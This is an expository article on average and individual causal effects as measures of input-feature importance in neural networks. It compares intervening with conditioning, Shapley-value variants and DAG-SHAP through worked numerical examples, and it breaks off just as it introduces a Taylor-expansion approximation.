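# Average and individual causal effects as measures of input-feature importance in neural networks

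## What the two measures are

A neural network computes an output from a list of input values, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record. A large network has so many trained weights that reading them rarely shows which inputs mattered for a particular output. Researchers therefore give each input a score, called an attribution, for its part in the output. Two of these scores come from the statistics of cause and effect. The individual causal effect is the change in a single example's output from setting one input to a chosen value. The average causal effect (ACE) is the average of that change over many examples.

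Both scores need something to compare the output with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a second input, the baseline. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without that cause. For an object-recognition network, they propose an all-black image as the baseline. For a causal effect, the simplest baseline is another value of the same input feature, so the score measures the effect of changing that feature from a to a′.

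### Setting an input and observing it

Asking which inputs caused a network's output means asking what the output would have been had those inputs been different. Patterns in the data do not answer this question, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose both inputs are 0 or 1, each half of the time, and always agree in the data. The output is then 1 in every example with x₂ = 1 and 0 in every example with x₂ = 0, so x₂ predicts the output perfectly even though the function does not depend on it. But if we set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as it usually does, the average output is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if we set x₂ to 0, so changing x₂ has no effect on the average output.

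The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation that distinguishes conditioning on a value from intervening to set it. E[y | x₂ = 1] is the mean output among examples that already have x₂ = 1 (here 1). The interventional expectation, E[y | do(x₂ = 1)], is the mean output after an intervention sets x₂ to 1 (here 1/2).

According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), a "causal method" in research on the inner workings of networks nearly always means one that intervenes in this way. The paper traces this practice to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory, which holds, roughly, that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. The theory has a known weakness when each of two inputs would have produced the output alone. Changing only one of them leaves the output the same, so a method that changes one input at a time misses both.

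### The network as a causal model

Interventions need a model that specifies what follows from them. A structural causal model has four parts:

- the variables of interest, which the literature calls endogenous;
- outside factors, or exogenous variables, which the model does not explain;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes and from outside factors;
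- a probability distribution over the outside factors, the only source of chance.

The intervention do(x = a) replaces the function for x with the constant a and leaves the other functions unchanged. The equations therefore have a direction, which an ordinary regression lacks. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, use the example of a student whose grade depends on hours of study. A teacher can use regression to estimate the hours from the grade, but giving the student extra points will not change the time spent studying.

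A feedforward network, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops, already has this form. Consider one with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = 4h₁ − 2h₂

Each line is a causal function. Putting the first two lines into the third removes the hidden units and leaves a model with inputs and an output only:

y = f(x₁, x₂) = 4·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂)

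Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Network Attributions* that the same substitution, carried out layer by layer, works for a feedforward network of any depth. They describe this step as marginalising out the hidden neurons. Marginalising usually involves averaging, but this step doesn't, because the inputs fully determine the hidden units.

The owner of a network can read off the functions that link its variables, which an epidemiologist would have to assume or estimate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, treats the graph of a network's computations as its causal graph, but explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats the inputs themselves as the outside factors, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues place outside factors behind the inputs. Several inputs can share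 one of these factors, which accounts for correlations such as those between neighbouring pixels. The choice affects which sets of inputs are likely, but not the output for a given set.

### The two definitions

Take one input, two values a and a′, and write r for the values of all the other inputs in one example. For the switch from a to a′:

- individual causal effect = f(a′, r) − f(a, r)
- average causal effect = the mean of f(a′, r) − f(a, r) over a stated population of r

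Both lines assume that the other inputs keep their values when the chosen one changes. Since the mean of the differences is the difference of the means, the average effect also equals E[y | do(x = a′)] − E[y | do(x = a)]. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the average effect this way, with the intervention do(x = a) as the baseline.

The table applies both definitions to the small network above, for three examples and a switch of x₁ from 0 to 1.

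| Example | x₁ in the data | x₂ | Output in the data | Output with x₁ set to 0 | Output with x₁ set to 1 | Individual causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | | | 8/3 | 4/3 | 10/3 | 2 |

In example A, setting x₁ to 1 gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the output falls to −2. In example C, x₁ is already 1, so the new run sets x₁ to 0, which gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 4. The average causal effect over the three examples is (−2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.

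Merely sorting the data by x₁ and comparing outputs would give a very different figure, 8. The one example with x₁ = 1 has an output of 8, and the two with x₁ = 0 have outputs of 0. Much of that difference is due to x₂, which happens to be largest in example C.

A report of an average effect should also state the population, because the average depends on it. In a population of four examples like A, one like B and one like C, the average effect would be (−8 + 4 + 4)/6 = 0, even though the switch changes the output in every example. This happens because the effect of x₁ depends on the value of x₂, which is called an interaction. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) aims to explain single predictions and distinguishes this from estimating a causal effect in a population.

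### Why the individual effect is computable

Statisticians usually regard individual causal effects as impossible to measure. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment and one year with a new surgery. If she receives the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery. At least half of the outcomes needed to calculate individual effects are always missing, so medical researchers use averages over groups of patients instead, with further assumptions to make the groups comparable.

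A network can run twice on the same example, once with the feature set to a and once with it set to a′, so the difference between the two outputs is exact. *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* describes a program that chooses among three actions. If we run it three times from the same state, with a different action each time, we can observe all three outcomes. Everything else must stay constant, including the random seed. If a network draws random numbers while it runs, two runs with different seeds would mix the effect of the input with the effect of chance. For a deterministic network, the average effect over a finite list of examples is also exact. It needs to be estimated only when the list represents a larger population or is too long to run in full.

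### Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

The two runs measure an effect on the network's output, which is easily confused with an effect on whatever the output is meant to predict. To avoid this confusion, Janzing and colleagues give each feature two variables, one for the true feature of the person or object and one for the value that somebody plugs into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the network changes only the plugged-in value. The calculation therefore requires no knowledge of how the true features cause one another, and its result is no evidence about what would happen if the true feature changed.

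Zhao and Hastie recall a medical case showing that an input's effect on a model's prediction can differ greatly from its effect on the real outcome. A learning algorithm trained on records of pneumonia patients associated asthma with a *lower* risk of death, because the hospitals had a policy of sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" does lower the model's predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma lowers the risk to patients, because an asthmatic left without hospital care may be at much higher risk.

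The two effects can differ in sign even when the data are clean and the equations are known. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) simulated parental income, school funding and graduates' salaries from equations in which higher parental income reduces the salary when funding is held constant. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the salary from the other two variables, but its predictions rose with income when funding was held constant.

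*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the distinction to define an irrelevant feature in two ways. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the prediction, whatever the values of the other inputs. This definition requires no data. A feature is causally irrelevant if the real outcome has the same distribution under every intervention on the feature. In the pneumonia case, asthma is relevant in both senses, but its effects on the prediction and on the real outcome have opposite signs.

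### Individual conditional expectation and partial dependence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues abbreviate the individual causal effect as "ICE", which causes some confusion. In much of the literature on interpreting models, ICE stands for *individual conditional expectation*, a type of plot that Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). The two are closely related, but the individual causal effect is a difference rather than a curve.

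An individual conditional expectation curve plots f(a, r) for every value of a, with one example's other inputs held at their observed values r. A data set with N examples gives N curves, and their average is the partial dependence plot, an older tool of Jerome Friedman's. The individual causal effect of a switch from a to a′ is the height of one example's curve at a′ minus its height at a. The average causal effect is the same difference on the partial dependence plot. Goldstein and colleagues also describe a centred version, which subtracts from each curve its height at a chosen point. If that point is a, the height of the centred curve at a′ is the individual causal effect.

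Their main example shows why the separate curves are useful. They simulated 1,000 examples from an equation in which the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of x₂ when x₃ is at least zero, and falls by 5 when x₃ is negative. The two cases are equally likely. The fitted model's partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell. In the equation itself, changing x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 has an individual effect of +5 or −5 in every example and an average effect of 0.

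Loftus and colleagues prove that individual conditional expectation curves show direct effects, meaning the effects of changing one input while the others are held at their observed values. The curves leave out any effect that an input has by changing other inputs. For this reason, Zhao and Hastie find the name "conditional expectation" potentially misleading. Even if the model matched the true process exactly, a curve would give the expected outcome only if the varied input affected none of the others.

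Zhao and Hastie also point out that the formula for partial dependence is identical in form to Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate a causal effect from observational data. An analyst can read the plot as an effect on the real outcome only if the model predicts well, none of the inputs averaged over is a consequence of the input under study, and those inputs block every path that links the input under study to the outcome through a common cause. These conditions are not necessary for reading the plot as an effect on the prediction.

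### Where the pairing comes from

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed the average causal effect as an attribution for neural networks and gave an efficient method for estimating it. They classed gradients and perturbations as individual causal effects. A perturbation method changes an input in one example and records the change in the output. When the change in the input is very small, dividing the change in the output by it gives the gradient.

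Their belief that theirs was the first causal approach to attribution in neural networks needs some qualification, because *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) had already defined an "expected causal effect" for inputs and learned concepts. That measure compares an intervention with no intervention and averages over the values that the input itself might take.

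The two definitions given by Chattopadhyay and colleagues differ in their baselines as well as in the averaging. Their individual effect subtracts the output without any intervention (an appendix instead subtracts the output at a slightly smaller value of the input). Their average effect subtracts the mean interventional expectation over values drawn uniformly from the input's range. In the three-row example, setting x₁ to 1 gives individual effects of −2, 4 and 0 against no intervention, with a mean of 2/3. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 1, the uniform baseline is 7/3 and the average effect at 1 is 10/3 − 7/3 = 1. The switch from 0 to 1 gave 2. All three figures are correct, but they come from different comparisons. The effect of the switch can still be calculated from the published definition of the average effect. The average effect at 0 is −1, and subtracting it from the average effect at 1 cancels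 the baseline and gives 2.

They argue that the values of the other inputs bias individual effects. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000), the gradient is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, and they say the larger score for x₁ comes entirely from x₂. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) makes the same objection. It is fair when someone presents the result for one example as though it held for the whole population. But for that one example, raising x₁ by one unit does raise the output by 1000, and with a matched switch the average effect is simply the average of individual effects like this one.

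## Deciding how the other inputs respond to an intervention

The definitions so far leave the other inputs at their values in the data, but in most data sets the inputs are correlated. If an analyst sets a patient's weight to 120 kg, the blood pressure in that patient's record may no longer be plausible, and the analyst must decide whether to change it too. There are three usual options, where R stands for the other inputs:

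| What the other inputs do | Expected output | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their usual joint distribution | mean of f(a, R) over all examples | How does the network's output depend on this input? |
| Follow the distribution they have when x = a | mean of f(a, R) over examples with x = a | What output should we expect once we learn that x = a? |
| Respond through a causal graph | mean of f(a, R) after x = a has changed its consequences | What would the network output if somebody changed the real feature? |

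The first row is the interventional expectation as defined so far, because setting x to a in every example leaves the other inputs as they are in the data. Janzing and colleagues point out that this breaks the dependence between x and the other inputs but preserves the dependences among the others. The three options agree if the inputs are independent and none causes another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate average effects.

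### The argument for intervening

In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two inputs always agree. Conditioning on x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while do(x₂ = 1) leaves it at 0.5. If a causal graph determines how the inputs respond, the result depends on the graph's arrows. If the real x₂ causes the real x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, so the output is 1. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third variable causes both, x₁ does not respond and the expected output stays at 0.5.

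Janzing and colleagues use this example to criticise a common way of calculating Shapley values. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is one input's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. To calculate it, we fix the inputs at their observed values one at a time, record how much the expected output changes at each step, and average each input's changes over all possible orders. For the example (1, 1), the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we draw the unfixed inputs conditionally on the fixed ones, x₁ and x₂ receive 0.25 each. If we draw them from their usual distribution, x₁ receives 0.5 and x₂ receives nothing.

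The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, uses conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with unconditional averages. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the unconditional averages are the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to replace them with better estimates of the conditional expectations.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the linear function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ when both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. With conditioning, the Shapley value of x₁ is

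β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the function does not depend on x₁, then β₁ = 0, but x₁ still receives ρβ₂x₁/2. With ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 1 and both inputs equal to 1, x₁ receives 0.4 out of a total of 1.

For two inputs, Rozenfeld also shows that the conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of causal Shapley values, one calculated as though x₁ caused x₂ and the other as though x₂ caused x₁. He concludes that conditioning treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. This is a strong objection to reading a conditional score as an input's effect, but a much weaker one if the analyst only wants to know how informative the input is about the output.

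The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add little to the argument, because their measure of error guaranteed that intervening would have the smaller errors. They compared the two approaches on linear functions, using simulated inputs and 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data. They measured error against the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which for a linear function is the interventional Shapley value itself.

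### The argument for conditioning

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither approach is right in every case. It recommends intervening to explain a particular model, and sees a case for conditioning when the aim is to learn about the process that generated the data.

As an example of explaining a model, they consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once with each approach, and then replaced as many as 10 features with their mean values, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking.

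This result follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the inputs, so setting feature i to its mean μᵢ lowers them by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). That is also the feature's interventional Shapley value for the log odds, so the interventional ranking puts the most effective change first. The experiment illustrates what the score means, but it doesn't show that applicants could act on it, because closing a bank account may also change other entries in the application.

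To study which Shapley values are better for learning about the data, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the summed expression of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional Shapley value, because conditioning gives some credit to genes that the lasso dropped but that correlate with genes it kept.

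However, the interventional ranking did about as well as the conditional one when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs during training. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditioning can also give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body-mass index, but it still received a share of the credit under conditioning because it correlates with the other features. They suggest using this to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its designers excluded. They acknowledge that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find features that stand in for an excluded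 attribute.

### Input combinations that the network never saw

Another advantage of conditioning is that it evaluates the network only on realistic inputs. Intervening can create combinations that never occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model whose inputs include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Setting the licence entry to "yes" for everybody creates twelve-year-olds with licences, and nothing in the training data determines the prediction for them.

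For example, suppose two inputs are equal in every training example and the target is their common value. The functions x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ all fit the data perfectly. If we switch x₁ from 0 to 1 and keep x₂ fixed, the effects are 1, 0 and 11. Each effect is correct for its function, but the training data give no reason to prefer one function to another. For a trained network, an average effect over combinations in which the two inputs differ may reflect arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights. Conditioning on x₁ gives a difference of 1 for all three functions, because x₂ changes with x₁. This comparison uses realistic combinations but does not show that the functions depend on different inputs.

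Rozenfeld says the problem affects any measure based on permuting a feature, which means shuffling its values among the examples, and not just Shapley values. Rozenfeld's source is *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, a 2019 paper by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou. According to its subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model".

The additional model could estimate how the other inputs vary with the chosen input, which amounts to conditioning. This estimate can be difficult to obtain, and an exact Shapley calculation needs one for every subset of the inputs. The number of subsets doubles with each added input. The additional model could instead be a second network trained without the chosen input. Comparing the two networks' errors shows whether other inputs can replace the chosen input, but not how the original network uses it.

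There are also remedies that keep the intervention:

- The analyst can restrict the population, for instance to people old enough to drive. The result is then an average effect for that group only.
- A smaller switch usually creates less unusual inputs than a large one.
- Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that changing one factor cannot produce an unrealistic input. This requires somebody to find the factors.

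Rozenfeld regards the difficulty as practical, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate poorly, and expects that analysts can often reduce it. How much it matters also depends on which inputs the network will encounter. If a faulty sensor could produce the odd combinations of values, it is useful to know how the network behaves on them.

### When one input changes another

An analyst who wants to know what would happen if someone changed the real feature also has to include its effects on the other inputs. Suppose that x₁ causes x₂ in the real world, with x₂ = 2x₁, and that the network computes f = x₁ + x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1 if x₂ stays fixed and by 3 if x₂ responds.

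| Input raised by 1 | Other input keeps its usual distribution | Conditioning | Other input responds through the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Conditioning agrees with the causal graph for x₁ but not for x₂. In examples where x₂ is higher by 1, x₁ is also higher by 0.5, so conditioning gives 1.5. Changing x₂ in the world would not change its cause, x₁, so the graph gives 1.

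*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* separates the two routes by which an input can affect the output. Take a switch of x from a to a′. Let Z be the children of x, meaning the other inputs that x directly causes, and let Z(a) be the values they take when x is set to a. Then:

- average direct effect = E[y | do(x = a′, Z = Z(a))] − E[y | do(x = a, Z = Z(a))]
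- average indirect effect = E[y | do(x = a, Z = Z(a′))] − E[y | do(x = a, Z = Z(a))]

The direct effect measures the result of changing x while its children keep their original values. The indirect effect measures the result of keeping x at its original value while its children take the values they would have had after the change. The total effect measures the result of letting both x and its children change. The next table gives the three effects of switching x₁ from 1 to 2, again with x₂ = 2x₁, for a network that adds its inputs and one that multiplies them.

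| Network | Output before | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |

The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is true of the first network but not the second, where the sum is 4 and the total effect is 6. The remaining 2 appears only when both inputs change, so it is an interaction. We can get parts that always add up to the total by changing x₁ first and then letting x₂ respond, which gives 2 + (8 − 4) = 6.

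An ordinary network has no links between its inputs, so running the network alone cannot reveal an indirect effect. The paper therefore adds these links to the network. Its motivating example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status influences education, and both influence job role. The paper treats a direct effect of status on predicted income as unfair, but an effect through education and job role as acceptable. An ordinary network doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

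The designer first draws the links from a causal graph of the real features, which may be incomplete. Training then alternates between two phases:

1. The links stay frozen while the rest of the network learns to predict the outcome from the recorded inputs.
2. The network takes from the data only the inputs that have no causes among the other inputs. It computes the remaining inputs through the links and makes its prediction from the result. All the weights change in this phase, and a penalty discourages computed inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

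In a simulation with three inputs, one input, W, affected the outcome only through the other two. The new method estimated the total effect of W with a root-mean-square error of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the best of four other methods. Removing the links leading out of W raised this error to 0.08. Averaged over the three inputs, the error was 0.06 for the new method and 0.08 for the best alternatives.

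The results on other data were mixed:

| Data | Average error, linked network | Average error, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Lung cancer | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Protein signalling | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The lung-cancer difference means little because the error of the linked network varied by ±0.33. The true causal graph for the car data is unknown, so the test used one drawn from domain knowledge, whose links were checked by asking GPT-3.5, a language model. The test cannot reveal mistakes in that graph. All these errors are measured against total effects, which also favoured the new method because three of the four alternatives do not measure indirect effects.

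The method assumes that no unobserved variable causes more than one feature. Its published estimation procedure updates only the children of x and leaves every other input at its usual mean. In a chain where x₁ causes x₂ and x₂ causes x₃, it would therefore miss the part of x₁'s effect that passes through x₃.

### Dividing a prediction among connected inputs

Even with the right causal graph, an average effect does not explain how several inputs combined to produce one prediction. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* gives the example of a model that predicts heart attack risk. On average, each additional unit of body-mass index adds 1 percentage point to the risk, and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. If one person's body-mass index is 5 units higher than another's and the first person sleeps 2 hours less, the average effects add up to 9 points. The actual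 difference might be 11 if the two features reinforce each other. An individual causal effect of changing both features together would give 11, but would not show how much each feature contributed.

The paper proposes a method for this called DAG-SHAP. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) An ordinary intervention sets a feature to a value, and everything the feature affects receives that value. DAG-SHAP instead intervenes on one arrow at a time, so x₁ can pass its new value to x₂ while the output still receives the old value of x₁, or the reverse. It calculates a Shapley value for each arrow, using only orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the Shapley values of its outgoing arrows, so it gets credit for what it passes on but not for what it inherited from its causes.

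*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) also separates what a feature contributes itself from what it inherits from other features, but it explains variation across a population instead of a single prediction. The paper uses the analogy of a relay race in which runner A hands over late, runner B loses more time, and runner C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added.

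Calculating an input's intrinsic contribution requires rewriting every input as a function of the outside factors, with one independent factor for each input. The contribution is the additional variation in the output that the input's own factor explains once some of the other factors are known. Rathore (2025), in *Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems*, measures this as a fraction of the output's variance. He stresses that the result is not an average causal effect, because the calculation conditions on outside factors and does not use the do-operator.

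A slight change to the earlier example allows an exact comparison. Let x₂ = 2x₁ + u, where x₁ and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let f = x₁ + x₂. The output is then 3x₁ + u, and its variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The individual example in the table has x₁ = 1 and u = 1, so x₂ = 3 and the output is 4.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of raising the input by 1, other input fixed | 1 | 1 |
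| Average effect of raising the input by 1, other input responding | 3 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley value for the example | 1 | 3 |
| DAG-SHAP for the example | 3 | 1 |
| Intrinsic contribution to the variance | 90% | 10% |

The interventional Shapley value gives x₂ the larger share because it counts the whole value of x₂, including the 2 that came from x₁. DAG-SHAP credits that 2 to x₁ instead. The intrinsic contribution also gives x₁ the larger share, but it depends on how much each factor varies. If u never varied, the intrinsic contribution of x₂ would be zero, even though changing x₂ by 1 would change the output by 1.

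The evidence that DAG-SHAP improves on competing methods is weaker than the paper suggests. A table in the paper lists DAG-SHAP as the only method with all four properties that its authors consider central, but they chose those properties themselves.

The DAG-SHAP paper's worked example is also inconsistent. In it, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is x₁ plus another random factor with the same distribution, and the output is the larger of the two inputs, which is always x₂. For the example (1, 2), the paper reports scores of 3/2 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, and argues that x₁ deserves more. These scores take the output before any intervention to be 0, while every other step averages over the random factors. The mean output is 1, and the paper's general definition also uses this kind of baseline. With a baseline of 1, DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each input. Ordinary interventions would give 1/4 to x₁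 and 3/4 to x₂, so DAG-SHAP still moves credit towards x₁.

Both methods need a causal graph. The DAG-SHAP paper objects that intrinsic contributions also require the outside factors, which a graph and ordinary data generally do not determine. Saha and colleagues' version avoids this problem by considering the inputs only in orders that place causes before their effects. In these orders, knowing the earlier inputs is as good as knowing their outside factors, so the analyst can estimate the contribution from ordinary data.

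### When an effect on the prediction is an effect in the world

All these calculations describe the network's output, even those that use a causal graph of the world. An analyst can interpret them as effects on the real outcome only if further conditions hold, and which conditions are needed depends on the effect being estimated.

Zhao and Hastie's conditions concern the total effect of a feature, so the analyst must not average over the variables it affects. If the real outcome in the example with x₂ = 2x₁ + u is also x₁ + x₂, an accurate network with both inputs gives x₁ an effect of 1, the direct effect, while an accurate network trained on x₁ alone gives 3, the total effect. Both effects are correct, but an analyst who wants the total effect has to leave x₂ out.

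Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They use the average effect of switching a binary feature from 0 to 1 with the other inputs fixed, and they make four assumptions:

- the statistical independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies;
- the model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features exactly;
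- there are no unobserved variables;
- none of the features is a consequence of the outcome.

The theorem states that, under these assumptions, a feature has a non-zero average effect if and only if it is a direct cause. The "only if" half, that only direct causes have a non-zero effect, is sound. Once we know all the direct causes, the other features add no information about the outcome, so switching any of them leaves an exact model's prediction unchanged.

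The other half fails when effects cancel. Suppose the outcome occurs with probability 0.9 when two binary features differ and 0.1 when they agree. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.8 if x₂ = 0 and lowers it by 0.8 if x₂ = 1. If x₂ equals 1 in half the population, the average effect of x₁ is 0, even though the individual effects show that x₁ is a direct cause. The assumption about independences does not exclude this case. For example, x₁ could equal 1 with probability 0.25, and x₂ could equal 1 with probability 0.8 when x₁ = 1 and 0.4 when x₁ = 0. Then x₂ equals 1 half of the time, and no two of x₁, x₂ and the outcome are independent.

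Unobserved variables create false positives. Cheng and colleagues give the example of ice-cream sales, which can raise a model's prediction of drownings without causing any, because the sales act as a proxy for the weather if it is missing from the data. They accept such a proxy as a substitute for the hidden cause, but identify three ways in which a feature can have a non-zero effect without being a cause or an acceptable substitute. Testing whether the feature and the outcome are independent detects two of these, but not the third, which involves chains of hidden common causes.

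A hidden cause that no feature reflects is more damaging. In simulations with logistic regression, the agreement between true direct causes and features with non-zero effects was 98–99% in the sparsest graphs when nothing was hidden. In somewhat denser graphs, it was 80–83% with two such hidden causes and about 70% with six. The model's accuracy also fell, from 77–79% to 63–65%, so poor accuracy is a reason to doubt a causal reading.

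An accurate model can still give a large average effect to an indirect cause. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict the cost of a car-insurance claim, using simulated data with known causes. Both models were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six largest average effects all belonged to direct causes of the cost (damage to the car and theft). In the random forest, a severe accident ranked fourth, although an accident affects the cost only through other variables such as the damage.

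The test also created impossible inputs. Each feature was split into separate yes-or-no entries, such as "severe damage" and "no damage". Under the paper's definition, an intervention switches one entry and keeps all the others fixed, so some inputs describe a car with both severe damage and no damage.

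## Computing an average causal effect

If the other inputs keep their values, anyone who can run the network can compute an average causal effect directly:

1. Draw n rows at random from the population of interest.
2. Set the input to a in every row and leave the other entries alone.
3. Run the network on the altered rows and average the outputs. This average estimates the interventional expectation, E[y | do(x = a)].
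4. Subtract the baseline, calculated from the same rows.

Computing the average effect of setting one input to one value takes n runs of the network, one for each row of data, so a curve of m values for each of k inputs takes n × m × k runs. With 1,000 rows, 20 values and the 784 pixels of a small image, that is about 16 million runs.

The standard error of the estimated expectation is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n outputs. For example, if f(a, b) = ab, with a and b independent and uniform between 0 and 10, setting a to 3 gives outputs of 3b, with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 8.66. The standard error is 0.87 with 100 rows and 0.087 with 10,000.

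Comparing two settings on the same rows reduces the error further. If we switch a from 3 to 4, the output changes by b in each row, and b has a standard deviation of only 2.89. Drawing a separate sample for each setting would make the standard error of the difference five times larger.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject this procedure, arguing that the estimate would have a high variance because networks have so many inputs, and that running through the training data for every setting would take too long. The first argument is weak because the standard error, s/√n, does not depend on the number of inputs. A probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so 10,000 rows give a standard error of at most 0.005. The second argument is stronger for slow networks with many inputs, although a random sample can replace the full training set.

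### Choosing the baseline

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the uniform baseline by averaging the interventional expectation over the input's range. In the example, E[ab | do(a)] = 5a, which averages 25 over the range from 0 to 10. The average causal effect of a = 3 is therefore 15 − 25 = −10.

The minus sign means that setting a to 3 gives a lower average output than a typical setting does. It does not mean that raising a lowers the output, which never happens in this example. The score at a = 5 is 0 even though the output depends on a, so an analyst has to look at the whole curve of scores to see whether an input matters on average.

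They would ideally use a point on the network's decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral, as the reference. With a fixed reference such as all zeros, scores can change when someone just adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to match. The uniform average moves with the inputs, so the scores stay the same. It also gives a score of 0 at every setting if the average output never changes. The uniform distribution represents not knowing which settings an intervener would choose. They also allow a known distribution of interventions or one meaningful value in its place. With a = 0 as the meaningful value, the score of a = 3 becomes 15 − 0 = 15.

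Averaging individual effects measured from each row's actual output can give a different score, as the three-row example showed. Here the mean actual output is also 25, so the result is again −10, but two changes to the data break the agreement:

| Data | Mean actual output | Averaged individual effects of a = 3 | Average causal effect of a = 3, uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a uniform on 0–10, independent of b | 25 | −10 | −10 |
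| a still ranges over 0–10 but averages 2, independent of b | 10 | +5 | −10 |
| a uniform on 0–10 and always equal to b | 33.3 | −18.3 | −10 |

Even the sign differs in the second row. Most examples have a value of a below 3, so setting a to 3 raises the output on average, but 3 is still low compared with the full range.

The uniform baseline is sensitive to extreme records. A single row with a = 100 would stretch the range to 0–100, raise the baseline to 250 and change the score of a = 3 from −10 to −235. Anyone who publishes such a score should give the range with it.

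The inputs' scores also need not add up to the difference between the output and its mean. In the example a = 3 and b = 4, the scores of −10 and −5 add up to −15, but the output of 12 is 13 below the mean. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they want to measure each input's influence, not divide the prediction among the inputs.

### The Taylor formula

To avoid running the network on many rows, Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it near the average input. A second-order Taylor expansion describes a function around one point by its value, its slopes and its curvatures there. The calculation for do(xᵢ = a) has five steps:

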